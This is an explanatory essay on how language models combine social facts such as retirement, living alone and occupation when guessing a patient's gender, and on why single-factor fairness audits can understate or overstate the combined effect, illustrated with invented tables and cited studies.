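If measurements have normally distributed errors and a correlation of ρ, k of them carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows, so it is a fair approximation for yes-or-no reports. Even moderate overlap between reports removes much of the gain from combining them.

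### Guessing from advertisements

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model gains from more evidence about the same person. The study used about 435,000 ads that 891 Australian Facebook users saw between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad in text, then guessed the user's gender and other attributes from a single browsing session of 3 to 50 ads. It also summarized its reasoning for each session. In a second stage, it read all of a user's summaries and guessed again.

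| Attribute | Correct from one session | Correct from whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 59.1% | 74.9% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 20.4% | 41.2% |
| Party preference | 35.1% | 39.9% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9.9% | 9.1% |

Chen and colleagues also tested education and employment, but they changed the categories between the two stages, so those results can't be compared. When they shuffled the order of the sessions, accuracy on gender was still 70.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more evidence rather than from seeing how the ads changed over time.

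The 74.9% is only about 11 points higher than a program would have scored by always answering "male", since 64% of the users who gave their gender as male or female were men. The paper's baseline is lower, at 36%, because it comes from always answering "female", the majority in the Australian census.

It is also well below what independent clues would give. The average user had 72 sessions. If each session's guess were independent and had a 59% chance of being right, a majority vote over 72 of them would be right about 94% of the time. Some users had far fewer sessions, and Gemini may have combined its summaries badly, but much of the gap is probably due to overlap between sessions. Facebook tends to show a person similar ads from one day to the next, so a woman whose interests attract ads aimed at men will look like a man in session after session.

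A stronger model can also infer more from a single session. In a sample of 100 sessions, each judged on its own, GPT-5 guessed gender correctly 76% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60%. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that GPT-5 could guess gender from one session about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash did from a whole history.

A long history can also contain a few strong clues, and these may matter more than many weak ones. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o infer the age and sex of 208 Reddit users from their comments and cite the comments it used as evidence. It succeeded 84.6% of the time and typically cited about 3% of a user's comments. The cited comments alone gave a 51.9% success rate, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. Much of the information was therefore in a few comments, though the rest of the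 history still helped.

Both are inference experiments that include gender, so they are closer to the French study than most evidence on combinations is. But they use ads and Reddit comments, which are not social determinants, and they measured whether guesses were right, not how far each fact shifted them.

### Models need not follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would combine clues, but a language model may combine them differently or rely on one clue and ignore the rest.

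Some recent models follow the rule closely when a prompt supplies all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly they were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as the mathematics requires. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical copies of a report as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed near the starting probability. However, a patient's record doesn't include likelihood ratios, so a model that does this calculation well might still count age twice when it reads "retired" and "widowed".

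Without such numbers, researchers can compare a model's updates with its own associations. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* for models without chat training, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. For example, they measured the probability a model assigned to someone's favourite author being Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare, before and after the person expressed a liking for "social observers". They then compared the change with the likelihood ratio implied by the model's own probabilities. The updates usually went in the right direction but were only 30% to 48% of the size that Bayes' rule requires, and larger models generally did better. If a model applied 40% of each update in the three-clue example, it would reach 66% instead of 84%, and the software would leave the field empty.

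Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a different departure from the rule when a tool or a user proposed an answer to a question. In arithmetic problems, the models gave their own initial log-odds a weight of 0.20 to 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. When several pieces of evidence arrived in sequence, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects and depended on their order. This task differs from guessing gender, but the result is a reason not to assume that the effects of clues on a model's guess simply add.

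Asking a model for its likelihood ratios is also unreliable. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a forecasting system updates its log-odds one piece of evidence at a time and can take earlier evidence into account, as the corrected formula requires. When the researchers asked a model directly for the logarithm of each ratio, the answers were too large and often had the wrong sign.

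### Repairing one feature at a time

Correcting factors one at a time can miss what their combination reveals, just as measuring them one at a time can. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed an influential way to "repair" a dataset so that nobody can predict a protected attribute from it. The method keeps each person's rank within their own group but gives both groups the same distribution of values. In the paper's invented example, a test score of 750 puts a woman at the 95th percentile of women and 500 puts a man at the 95th percentile of men, so both receive 625.

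For data with several features, Feldman and colleagues repair each feature individually. Their proof that the result is fair covers a single feature. It extends to several if the features are independent given gender, because every likelihood ratio is then 1 and so is their product. Without independence it can fail completely, as in this invented group of 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
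|---|---|---|
| Retired, lives alone | 40 | 10 |
| Retired, lives with others | 10 | 40 |
| Not retired, lives alone | 10 | 40 |
| Not retired, lives with others | 40 | 10 |

In this example, half of the men and half of the women have retired, and half of each group lives alone. Neither fact alone helps predict gender, so repairing the features one at a time would change nothing. Yet anyone who knows both facts can guess gender correctly 80% of the time. Unlike the three-clue example, this one involves interaction, because retired people who live alone are more likely to be men, while other people who live alone are more likely to be women.

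Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, noted that repairing features separately had worked well in Feldman and colleagues' examples but could not guarantee fair predictions. To show the problem, they simulated 10,000 people with two features that were much more closely related in one group than in the other. Repairing each feature separately narrowed the gap between the groups' predictions, but one group still had many more very high predictions. Repairing the two features together almost eliminated the difference.

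Their joint repair works like the corrected version of Bayes' rule. It adjusts the first feature for the protected attribute, the second for the protected attribute and the repaired first feature, and so on. When they used it to predict rearrest from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, the predictions became nearly identical across racial groups, and accuracy fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the method requires a good statistical model at every step, and they checked the repaired data only for pairs of variables, so they could have missed information that appears only when three or more are combined.

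Not all later researchers have followed this approach. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) defines repair for all of a person's features together, while *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) still scores its repairs one feature at a time. The original method is also still available in AIF360, a software toolkit for reducing bias, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025).

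A more obvious weakness of repairs that skip some features is that those features can preserve the disparity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) corrected every decision that its audit flagged as biased in a standard income dataset. Before the corrections, the disadvantaged sex received favourable decisions at 8% of the other sex's rate. Afterwards the figure was 45%, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. The audit had not corrected for education and working hours because it treated them as legitimate measures of merit, but both were correlated with sex and accounted for much of the remaining difference.

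Feldman and colleagues test for bias by trying to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining features at once, even though their repair handles the features separately. Run on the repaired data, this test would catch the failure in the table above, but only if its classifier can use combinations of features rather than just add up their separate effects.

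## When a combination differs from the sum of its parts

In the last invented table, neither retirement nor living alone helped predict gender, but together they predicted it correctly 80% of the time. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Most interactions are much weaker. Some appear when an analyst measures effects in percentage points but disappear in log-odds, so a claim that two facts interact means little unless the analyst names the scale.

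### A difference of differences

Let p be the probability that a model guesses "man", with two subscripts for the facts about a person. The first is 1 for retired people and the second is 1 for people who live alone, so p10 belongs to a retired person who lives with others. The interaction is the effect of retirement among people who live alone, minus its effect among people who live with others:

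interaction = (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00) = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives this formula for epidemiologists, who use it to study how causes of disease combine. The result is the same if the two facts swap places, so retirement changes the effect of living alone by the same amount that living alone changes the effect of retirement.

Suppose the probability of "man" is 40% for someone with neither fact, 50% for someone who has only retired and 55% for someone who only lives alone. The separate effects are 10 and 15 points, so the additive baseline for a retired person who lives alone is 65%. What the model actually does with that person could fall into any of these cases:

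| Actual probability of "man" | Interaction | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +10 points | More than the sum |
| 65% | 0 | Accumulation only |
| 60% | −5 points | Less than the sum |
| 30% | −35 points | Reversal |

In a reversal, a factor's effect changes direction depending on another factor. If the probability for retired people who live alone is 30%, retirement lowers the probability from 55% to 30% for people who live alone but raises it from 40% to 50% for people who live with others. If it is 60% instead, retirement raises the probability in both groups, but by less for people who live alone.

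The sign of an interaction is easy to misread when two facts shift the guess in opposite directions. The models in the French study tended to guess "woman" for students and "man" for manual workers. A positive interaction between the two would mean that the models guess "man" more often for students with manual jobs than the separate effects predict. The combined effect could still be small, because the two facts could mostly cancel out.

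Metrics called "intersectional" don't necessarily isolate the interaction between factors. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) found in experiments on synthetic data that current metrics respond more to the accumulated effects of separate factors than to their interaction.

### Adding education

A third subscript can record education, with 1 for people who left school early. An analyst can now calculate the two-way interaction between retirement and living alone twice, once for early leavers and once for everyone else. The three-way interaction is the difference between the results:

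three-way interaction = (p111 − p101 − p011 + p001) − (p110 − p100 − p010 + p000)

If the three-way interaction is zero, education may still shift the guess, but it doesn't change how retirement and living alone combine. The total effect of the three facts, p111 − p000, is the sum of seven terms: three separate effects, three two-way interactions (each measured in people without the remaining fact) and the three-way interaction.

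Three factors can interact even if no pair of them shows an effect. Suppose a model is told whether a person left school early, is retired, and lives alone. It gives "man" a probability of 75% when exactly one or all three of these facts apply, and 25% when none or two do. If all eight combinations are equally common, the average is 50% for every combination of two facts, so an auditor who tested only pairs would find nothing. Social facts are unlikely to follow this pattern, but the example shows that finding no effect in any pair doesn't logically rule out an effect of all three together.

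### Living alone, in work and in retirement

Here is a reversal with less extreme numbers, also invented. The population has 100 working men, 100 working women, 100 retired men and 100 retired women.

| | Men | Women | Odds of "man" | Probability of "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work, lives alone | 40 | 20 | 2.00 | 67% |
| In work, lives with others | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Retired, lives alone | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 33% |
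| Retired, lives with others | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 57% |

Half of the retired people are men, so knowing only that someone is retired doesn't help in guessing their gender. Knowing only that someone lives alone doesn't help either, because 60 of the 120 people who live alone are men. But knowing both facts does help. Among people who live alone, the odds are 2:1 that a worker is a man and 2:1 that a retired person is a woman.

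Living alone raises the probability of "man" by 24 points among workers and lowers it by 24 points among retired people. The interaction is therefore −48 points, or −1.96 in log-odds. A table for living alone would show only the average, in which the two effects cancel out.

The size of an interaction also depends on the starting point. The formula starts from someone with neither fact, here a worker who lives with others, at 43%. Living alone adds 24 points and retirement adds 14, so the additive baseline for a retired person living alone is 81%, which is 48 points above the true 33%. Rahul and colleagues start from the average person and add each fact's average shift. Both shifts are zero in this table, so the simplest version of their method gives a baseline of 50%, only 17 points above the true figure. Both methods detect the interaction, but readers can't compare sizes across studies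 without checking which method the researchers used.

### How real is the reversal?

In French census data, living alone is weak evidence about gender by itself, and the gender it suggests depends on age. *Couples – Family – Households in 2021* (2024), from the French statistics office Insee, reports that 5.13 million men and 6.54 million women lived alone in 2021, so men were 44% of the total. Insee's *Ménages, couples et familles* (2022) reports that most people under 55 who live alone are men, while eight in ten people over 80 who live alone are women.

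Eurostat's *Household composition statistics* (2023) and Insee's *En 2021, une personne de 65 ans ou plus sur trois vit seule* (2025) provide real percentages to compare with the invented ones. The last column gives the odds of "man" for a person who lives alone, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the age group.

| Group | Men living alone | Women living alone | Odds of "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
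| Invented, in work | 40% | 20% | 2.00 |
| EU, aged 25 to 54 | 18.6% | 11.5% | 1.62 |
| Invented, retired | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| EU, aged 65 and over | 20.9% | 40.8% | 0.51 |
| France, aged 85 and over | 28% | 53% | 0.53 |

The invented figures for retired people almost exactly match those for Europeans over 65. The invented figures for workers are too extreme, since younger men are only 1.6 times as likely as younger women to live alone. The interaction between living alone and age in the EU figures is about −1.5 in log-odds, roughly three-quarters of the invented one.

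The link between living alone and gender reverses at around retirement age. In the European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe* (2025), men make up 63% of adults living alone without children at ages 25 to 54, 49% at 55 to 64 and 29% from 65. Insee attributes the pattern in later life to men dying earlier and usually being older than their partners, which leaves more women widowed.

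These figures differ from the invented example in two important ways. First, old age isn't neutral. It makes "woman" more likely even without household type, because men are only 43% of French people over 65 and 32% of those over 85. Second, the figures divide people by age, which is only a rough stand-in for retirement, since about two-thirds of Europeans aged 55 to 64 still have a job.

VanderWeele and Knol warn that a factor that seems to change an effect may only be a stand-in for the real cause. If a drug worked better for people with one hair colour, the real cause might be a gene associated with that colour, and dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. Similarly, retirement might seem to change what living alone indicates about gender when age is responsible. An auditor who can edit a patient's record could test this by changing "retired" to "employed" and keeping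 the age fixed.

The European Commission does report one small reversal by employment status, in whether men or women are more at risk of poverty. Among adults living alone without children, 64% of unemployed men and 57% of unemployed women are at risk. The figures are 23% of men and 27% of women among the retired, and 13% for both among those in work. Within this population, being at risk of poverty is therefore slight evidence that an unemployed person is a man or that a retired person is a woman, and no evidence of the sex of someone in work.

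Social class may complicate the pattern further. Insee notes that women who had been managers lived with a partner less often than other women during their working years, but slightly more often after 65. Among men aged 65 to 84, 78% of former managers and 71% of former manual workers live with a partner. The link between household type and gender could therefore depend on both age and occupation. That would be a three-way interaction, but these figures aren't detailed enough to establish one.

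None of this shows that a language model has learned the reversal. In the French hospital study, the models tended to predict "man" for retired patients and "woman" for patients living with others. A model that added those two associations would be especially likely to predict "man" for a retired patient who lives alone. But most people over 65 who live alone are women, so a model that had learned the population pattern would predict "woman". The study's published odds ratios are consistent with either kind of model, and hospital patients may differ from the general population.

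### The same clues on two scales

The three clues from the Bayes example (retirement, living alone and leaving school early) add up exactly in log-odds, so on that scale they don't interact. In percentage points they do, and the direction depends on the starting probability:

| Probability of "man" before the clues | Sum of the three separate effects | Effect of all three together |
|---|---|---|
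| 10% | 19 points | 27.5 points |
| 50% | 41 points | 34 points |
| 90% | 12 points | 8 points |

Every row uses the same likelihood ratios, but the results differ because a given step in log-odds changes a probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Starting from 10%, each clue moves the probability toward 50%, so the next clue has more effect, while starting from 50%, each clue moves it away, so the next has less. Most of the shortfall in the 50% row comes from the two-way interactions, which total −5.7 points, compared with −0.9 for the three-way interaction.

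An interaction can be positive on an additive scale and negative on a multiplicative one. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer, where the risk per 1,000 people was 1.1 for those with neither exposure, 6.7 for those exposed only to asbestos, 9.5 for those who only smoked and 45 for those with both. Adding the separate effects to the baseline gives a risk of 15.1, far below the actual 45. But smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so if the effects multiplied, both together would raise it by a factor of about 53. The actual factor is 41.

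If two factors both matter, they can't combine without interaction in differences and in risk ratios at once. No interaction in differences means p11 = p10 + p01 − p00, and none in ratios means p11 = p10 × p01 / p00. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) = 0

so at least one factor must have no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting, because it only confirms that both factors do something.

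This rule has an exception when effects are measured with odds instead of risk ratios, and the exception matters for gender guesses, which often centre on 50%. Suppose the probability is 30% with neither fact, 50% with either one alone and 70% with both. Each fact adds 20 percentage points and 0.85 in log-odds, whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on either scale. This happens only because the probabilities are symmetrical around 50%.

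A reversal doesn't depend on the choice between these scales. If living alone raises the probability of "man" among workers and lowers it among retired people, it does the same to the odds and the log-odds. Reversals also matter more for decisions. VanderWeele and Knol describe a comparison of two breast cancer therapies, only one of which included the drug tamoxifen. Patients did better without tamoxifen if they were under 50 and had low progesterone receptor levels, and better with it otherwise. Even with unlimited supplies of both therapies, a doctor would need to know a patient's age and receptor level to choose between them.

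### Which scale for which question

Percentage points are the right scale for questions about consequences, such as how many patients would get the wrong entry in a gender field. In VanderWeele and Knol's example, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in most people, and from 4% to 10% in people with a particular genotype. The drug multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction in ratios. But treating 100 people would cure six more if they have the genotype, and three more if they don't. If the drug raised the rate only to 9% in people with the genotype, their ratio would be lower (2.25), but treating 100 of them would still produce five extra cures, compared with three in the other group.

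Log-odds are better than percentage points for studying how a model combines evidence. A model that treats retirement and living alone as independent clues will show no interaction in log-odds, whatever the starting probability. The same model will usually show an interaction in percentage points, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is curved. An analyst might mistake this effect for something the model has learned about retired people who live alone.

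Log-odds may also make it easier to compare models with different starting probabilities. VanderWeele and Knol cite a medical review of 125 sets of combined trials. Effects varied detectably between trials in 47% of the sets when measured as differences in probability, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that this gap could be because the tests for variation differ in sensitivity.

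They advise reporting both scales, which few researchers do. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% examined interaction but only one reported a measure based on differences, probably because standard software for logistic regression produces the ratio version automatically. The simplest solution for an audit is to publish the probability for every cell, so that readers can calculate either measure.

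When a study publishes only ratios, a reader can still recover the direction of the interaction in percentage points. The formula is known as the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1

Each RR is a risk ratio, meaning the probability in that cell divided by the probability with neither fact. Odds ratios can replace risk ratios only if the outcome is rare (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023), and a guess of "man" isn't rare. With odds ratios of 1.5 for retirement, 2 for living alone and 3 for both, the formula gives 3 − 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, which suggests that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. But from a starting probability of 50%, these odds ratios give probabilities of 60%, 67% and 75%, so the combined effect is 1.7 points smaller than the sum.

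### Whole-number answers from 1 to 7

Rahul and colleagues had models answer on rating scales, as did the French study, and the steps on such scales may be unequal. On the French scale, nobody knows whether a model's move from "uncertain" to "possibly male" reflects as much evidence as a move from "probably male" to "male". If the steps are unequal, clues that add in log-odds will not add in scale points.

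The scale also stops at 7 and allows only whole numbers. Suppose a model's underlying leaning can take any value, and its answer is the nearest number on the scale. The invented cases below show the leaning before the arrow and the answer after it.

| What happens | Neither fact | Retired | Lives alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding creates an interaction | 4.0 → 4 | 4.3 → 4 | 4.3 → 4 | 4.6 → 5 | 0 → +1 |
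| Rounding hides an interaction | 4.0 → 4 | 4.6 → 5 | 4.6 → 5 | 5.6 → 6 | +0.4 → 0 |
| The ceiling creates an interaction | 5 → 5 | 6 → 6 | 7 → 7 | 8 → 7 | 0 → −1 |
| The ceiling hides an interaction | 5 → 5 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 9 → 7 | +2 → 0 |

Averaging over many patients reduces the rounding problem. Their other circumstances give them different starting points, so a small shift pushes only some of them over a rounding boundary. Averaging repeat runs on the same patient helps much less if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Some distortion can survive even in a large sample. When Rahul and colleagues built data without any interaction and rounded the answers to a four- or five-point scale, about 3 of the 738 pairs of values still showed a detectable interaction.

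Averaging doesn't remove the ceiling effect, which is strongest in confident models. On the neutral French records, Llama-3.1-8B's guesses were typically so close to the ends of the scale that more evidence in the same direction could barely move them, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed nearer the middle. An analyst could therefore find that facts combine to less than their sum in Llama but not in Qwen, even if both models combined them in the same way.

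A yes-or-no cut-off is an extreme form of rounding. The hypothetical hospital software with the 75% cut-off would fill in the gender field for a patient who lives alone and left school early, but not for a patient who did only one of these. If a filled-in field counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, or 100 percentage points. It also fits a stricter, mechanistic definition that VanderWeele and Knol discuss, in which an outcome occurs if both causes are present but not if only one is. Yet the model only added up its evidence, so the interaction comes entirely from the cut-off.

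## When a single-factor audit understates the effect, and when it does not

The usual case against single-factor audits rests on three premises:

1. A person's record contains many facts at once.
2. A single-factor audit either averages over the other facts or holds them fixed.
3. What matters to the person is the total shift that all the facts produce together.

Whether a single-factor audit understates the effect depends on how the model combines the facts and on which facts tend to occur together. Critics conclude that it does understate the effect, but this doesn't follow from their premises, which are mostly sound.

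The first premise holds for almost any real record, but it matters only if the model uses more than one of the facts. The second is true by definition, but an average over other people can be larger or smaller than the effect on a particular person. Whether the third holds depends on the question being asked. A patient whose record shows the wrong gender is affected by the total shift, whatever caused it. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned a stereotype about retired people needs the effect of retirement alone.

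Whether a single-factor audit understates the effect also depends on whether the reader compares the total shift with the largest separate effect or with the sum of the separate effects. In the earlier example of three clues, the total shift was 34 points. The largest separate effect was half of that, which suggests the audit understates the shift, but the separate effects added up to 41 points, which suggests it overstates the shift.

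The gap between two groups in a single-factor audit is never larger than the gap between the combinations of factors with the highest and lowest rates, because each group's rate is a weighted average of the rates for the combinations within it. If a model guesses "man" for 65% of retired people and 50% of everyone else, some combination must have a rate of at least 65% and another a rate of 50% or less. The definition in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) has this property, so limiting the differences between combinations also limits the differences between groups defined by one factor. But this concerns the most extreme combinations, and most people may be in others.

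### Two kinds of single-factor audit

Let f(x, c) be the probability that a model assigns to "man" for a given person. Here x is 1 if the audited fact applies and 0 if it doesn't, and c stands for all the other facts about the person.

An audit of real records, like the French study, measures a marginal association:

marginal association = average of f(1, c) among people with the fact − average of f(0, c) among people without it

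The two averages cover different people, who may also differ in their other facts. The association therefore has two parts:

own effect = average of f(1, c) − f(0, c) among people with the fact

background difference = average of f(0, c) among people with the fact − average of f(0, c) among people without it

The own effect is how much the fact itself changes the model's guesses about people who have it. The background difference is the gap that would remain if the model ignored the fact, because people who have it may also differ in other ways. Retired people, for example, may have had different jobs from people who are not retired. A two-by-two table gives only the sum of the two.

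The other kind of audit starts from one fixed profile, c*, and changes one fact at a time:

one-at-a-time effect = f(1, c*) − f(0, c*)

If an auditor changes "retired" to "employed" in a single invented record and nothing else, the two versions have no background differences, but the result applies only to that profile.

Rahul and colleagues avoided most of the background difference by drawing the attributes of their fictional personas independently of one another, except that they paired each caste only with religions in which it occurs. Personas with and without a given attribute therefore had a similar mix of other attributes, so each attribute's marginal association was close to its average own effect.

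### Fourteen profiles out of 8,192

With 13 yes-or-no facts, a one-at-a-time audit tests the starting profile and 13 others that each differ from it in one fact. That is 14 of the 8,192 possible combinations, or 0.17%. The audit never tests a profile with two changes, so it can't detect interactions between facts.

Saltelli and Annoni criticised changing one factor at a time, for mathematical models in general, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) summarise the geometric argument in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If three factors are the dimensions of a cube, with the starting profile at the centre, changing one factor at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every tested point therefore lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. This sphere fills about half of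 the cube, but its ten-dimensional equivalent fills only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional cube. Saltelli (2016) likens being unable to reach the other 99.75% to "total blindness" about what the model does.

That comparison is too strong for some models. If the effects add on a scale the auditor knows, the 14 results are exactly enough to calculate the starting value and the 13 effects, and from these the auditor can calculate the results for the other 8,178 combinations. Saltelli and colleagues allow for this by exempting models proved to be linear. But the audit has no result left over to check whether the effects add.

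The share of combinations that a one-at-a-time audit tests also differs from the share of people it covers, because some combinations are rare or impossible. The 958 French patients could fill at most 12% of all combinations. Suppose the starting profile has the more common value of each fact, and people differ from it on each fact with a probability of 20%, independently. About 23% of people then match one of the audit's 14 profiles. If the probability is 50%, only 0.17% do. The audit is therefore much more informative if its starting profile is typical.

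Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep changing one input at a time. Models crash less often when fewer inputs change, and modellers trust their starting point. Some may also prefer not to reveal how uncertain their results are. Another reason is that if only one input changes, any change in the output must come from it, which is also an advantage for auditors.

### How an audit can miss the total

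A single-factor audit can understate a combined effect simply because it never calculates it. Several facts that are each weak evidence of a protected attribute can together lead a model to a confident guess. If the audit publishes only a pass or fail for each fact, readers can't work out the combined effect themselves.

An unrepresentative starting profile can also make an effect look small. If a model already gives a builder a 97% chance of being a man, a factor that doubles the odds adds only 1.5 percentage points. Starting from 50%, the same factor adds 17. The direction can also be wrong. In the invented example, living alone made "man" more likely for workers and less likely for retired people, so an auditor who started from a worker's profile would get the wrong sign for every retired person.

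The same problem can make an audit overstate effects. When the model is undecided about a bare profile, each added fact has close to its maximum effect in percentage points. Most real patients have an occupation and other facts that have already moved the guess away from 50%, so one more fact may move it much less.

A cut-off can hide an effect completely. The hospital software, for example, filled in a gender field only when several clues together took the model's prediction past 75%.

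Effects can also cancel out when an auditor averages over groups, as they did in the living-alone example (+24 points for workers and −24 for retired people). If 70% of people were workers instead of half, the average would be about +10 points, which is less than half the size of the effect on either group and in the wrong direction for retired people. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but effects partly cancel whenever they differ in direction between groups.

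### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case of cancellation. A classifier approves only Black men and white women, in a population where the four combinations of race and gender are equally common.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

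A classifier can reject every Black woman and every white man even though separate audits by race and gender find no difference. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side. Fairness gerrymandering can be deliberate or accidental. In this example, people's race and gender are known, but the arithmetic is the same when a model guesses gender from whether someone is retired and whether they live alone.

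Their remedy is to test many subgroups. For each one, they multiply its share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below a chosen limit. For Black women in the example, the result is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. An auditor can't require equal treatment of every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. So the subgroups have to come from a restricted set, such as all combinations of the protected attributes.

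Finding the worst subgroup is equivalent to a learning problem. If some combination of attributes has an unusual approval rate, the attributes must help to predict the classifier's decisions, so an auditor can train a second model to predict those decisions and examine what it has learned. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no method can always do this quickly when there are many attributes. With only 13 yes-or-no attributes, however, a computer can check every group. Each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, which gives 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, groups. Having too few people in the smaller groups is a more serious problem.

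Weighting by group size makes the measurements more reliable, but it gives less weight to disparities that affect small groups. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Kearns and colleagues' measure for the minority is 0.7 × m × (1 − m), where m is its share of the population. The measure is 0.175 if the minority is half the population and only 0.007 if it is 1%, although the classifier treats its members the same way in both cases. Foulds and colleagues instead compare the groups' probabilities as ratios, so the approval rates differ by a factor of eight whatever the size of the minority. However, an auditor needs enough people in every group to estimate these ratios.

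Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme problems in classifiers they trained on real data with standard methods. It is less clear how common these problems are. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes fairness violations as pervasive in a 2019 follow-up by the same team, even with methods that satisfied fairness constraints for single groups. Molina and Loiseau (2022) interpret the follow-up differently, saying that unfairness between single groups and unfairness between combinations were unrelated in some of its experiments, correlated in others and sometimes equal.

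### When separate effects are enough

If the effects of social factors add in log-odds, without interactions, an auditor can sum the separate effects to get the total. Each effect must be adjusted, meaning it compares people who match on the other factors. A regression that includes all the factors can estimate these adjusted effects, but a set of two-by-two tables can't.

This is true even if the facts are uncorrelated. Suppose half of all patients have manual jobs and half have clerical jobs, whether or not they have retired. Retirement doubles the odds of "man" in both groups, raising the probability from 80% to 89% for manual jobs and from 30% to 46% for clerical ones. The average probability is 55% for working people and 67.5% for retired people, which gives a marginal odds ratio of 1.70, smaller than the ratio of 2 that applies to every patient. The average effect of 12.5 percentage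 points is correct. An auditor who sums the logarithms of marginal odds ratios will therefore tend to understate the total, even when the facts do not interact in log-odds.

A single-factor audit can also come close to measuring the total effect when one fact largely determines the model's guess. The largest odds ratio for manual workers in the French study was 17.64, which raises a 50% probability to 94.6%. Multiplying those odds by 1.31, the smallest ratio for retirement, raises the probability only to 95.9%. The two ratios may come from different models, so this calculation illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a result of the study. The next section includes experimental evidence on how often one fact dominates.

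When facts shift a prediction in opposite directions, the largest separate effect overstates their combined effect. If being a student triples the odds of "woman" and having a manual job triples the odds of "man", each moves a 50% probability by 25 points, but a student with a manual job stays at 50%. An audit that listed only the two separate effects could leave readers worried about a person for whom the model gives "woman" and "man" equal probability.

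Tests of language models also show changes in both directions. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added attributes to test items that each mentioned one, while keeping the correct answers the same. On tasks with a right answer, the additions made the ten models fail some items they had passed and pass others they had failed. These changes could largely offset each other in the average score. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026), the direction depended on the combination. When the text contained the answer, models were more accurate on items that matched stereotypes about race and social class, but five of the six were less accurate on items that matched stereotypes about race and gender. These tests don't involve guessing gender, but they are a reason not to assume that adding facts always increases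 bias.

### When occupation makes retirement look important

Correlated facts can make a single-factor audit show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a model uses only occupation, which for retired people means their last job. It predicts "man" for 80% of people with manual jobs and 30% of people with clerical jobs, whether they are working or retired.

| | Share with manual jobs | Share with clerical jobs | Guessed "man" |
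|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% |
| Working | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50% |

The odds of "man" are 65/35 for retired people and 50/50 for working people, so the odds ratio for retirement is 1.86. But changing "working" to "retired" in a record would not change the guess, so retirement's own effect is zero and the whole 15-point gap is a background difference. An auditor could find this by comparing retired and working people within each occupation, where the odds ratio is 1.

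Multiplying the separate odds ratios would then overstate the combined effect. The odds ratio for manual jobs is 9.33, since 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 30% to odds of 0.43. An auditor who started from a working person with a clerical job and multiplied the odds by both ratios would predict 88% for a retired manual worker. This is higher than the true figure of 80% because the ratio for retirement counts part of the effect of occupation a second time.

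The invented ratio of 1.86 is within the range that Ngo and colleagues report for retirement, so occupation alone could produce a result of that size. The French records could help show whether it did, because they all include an occupation.

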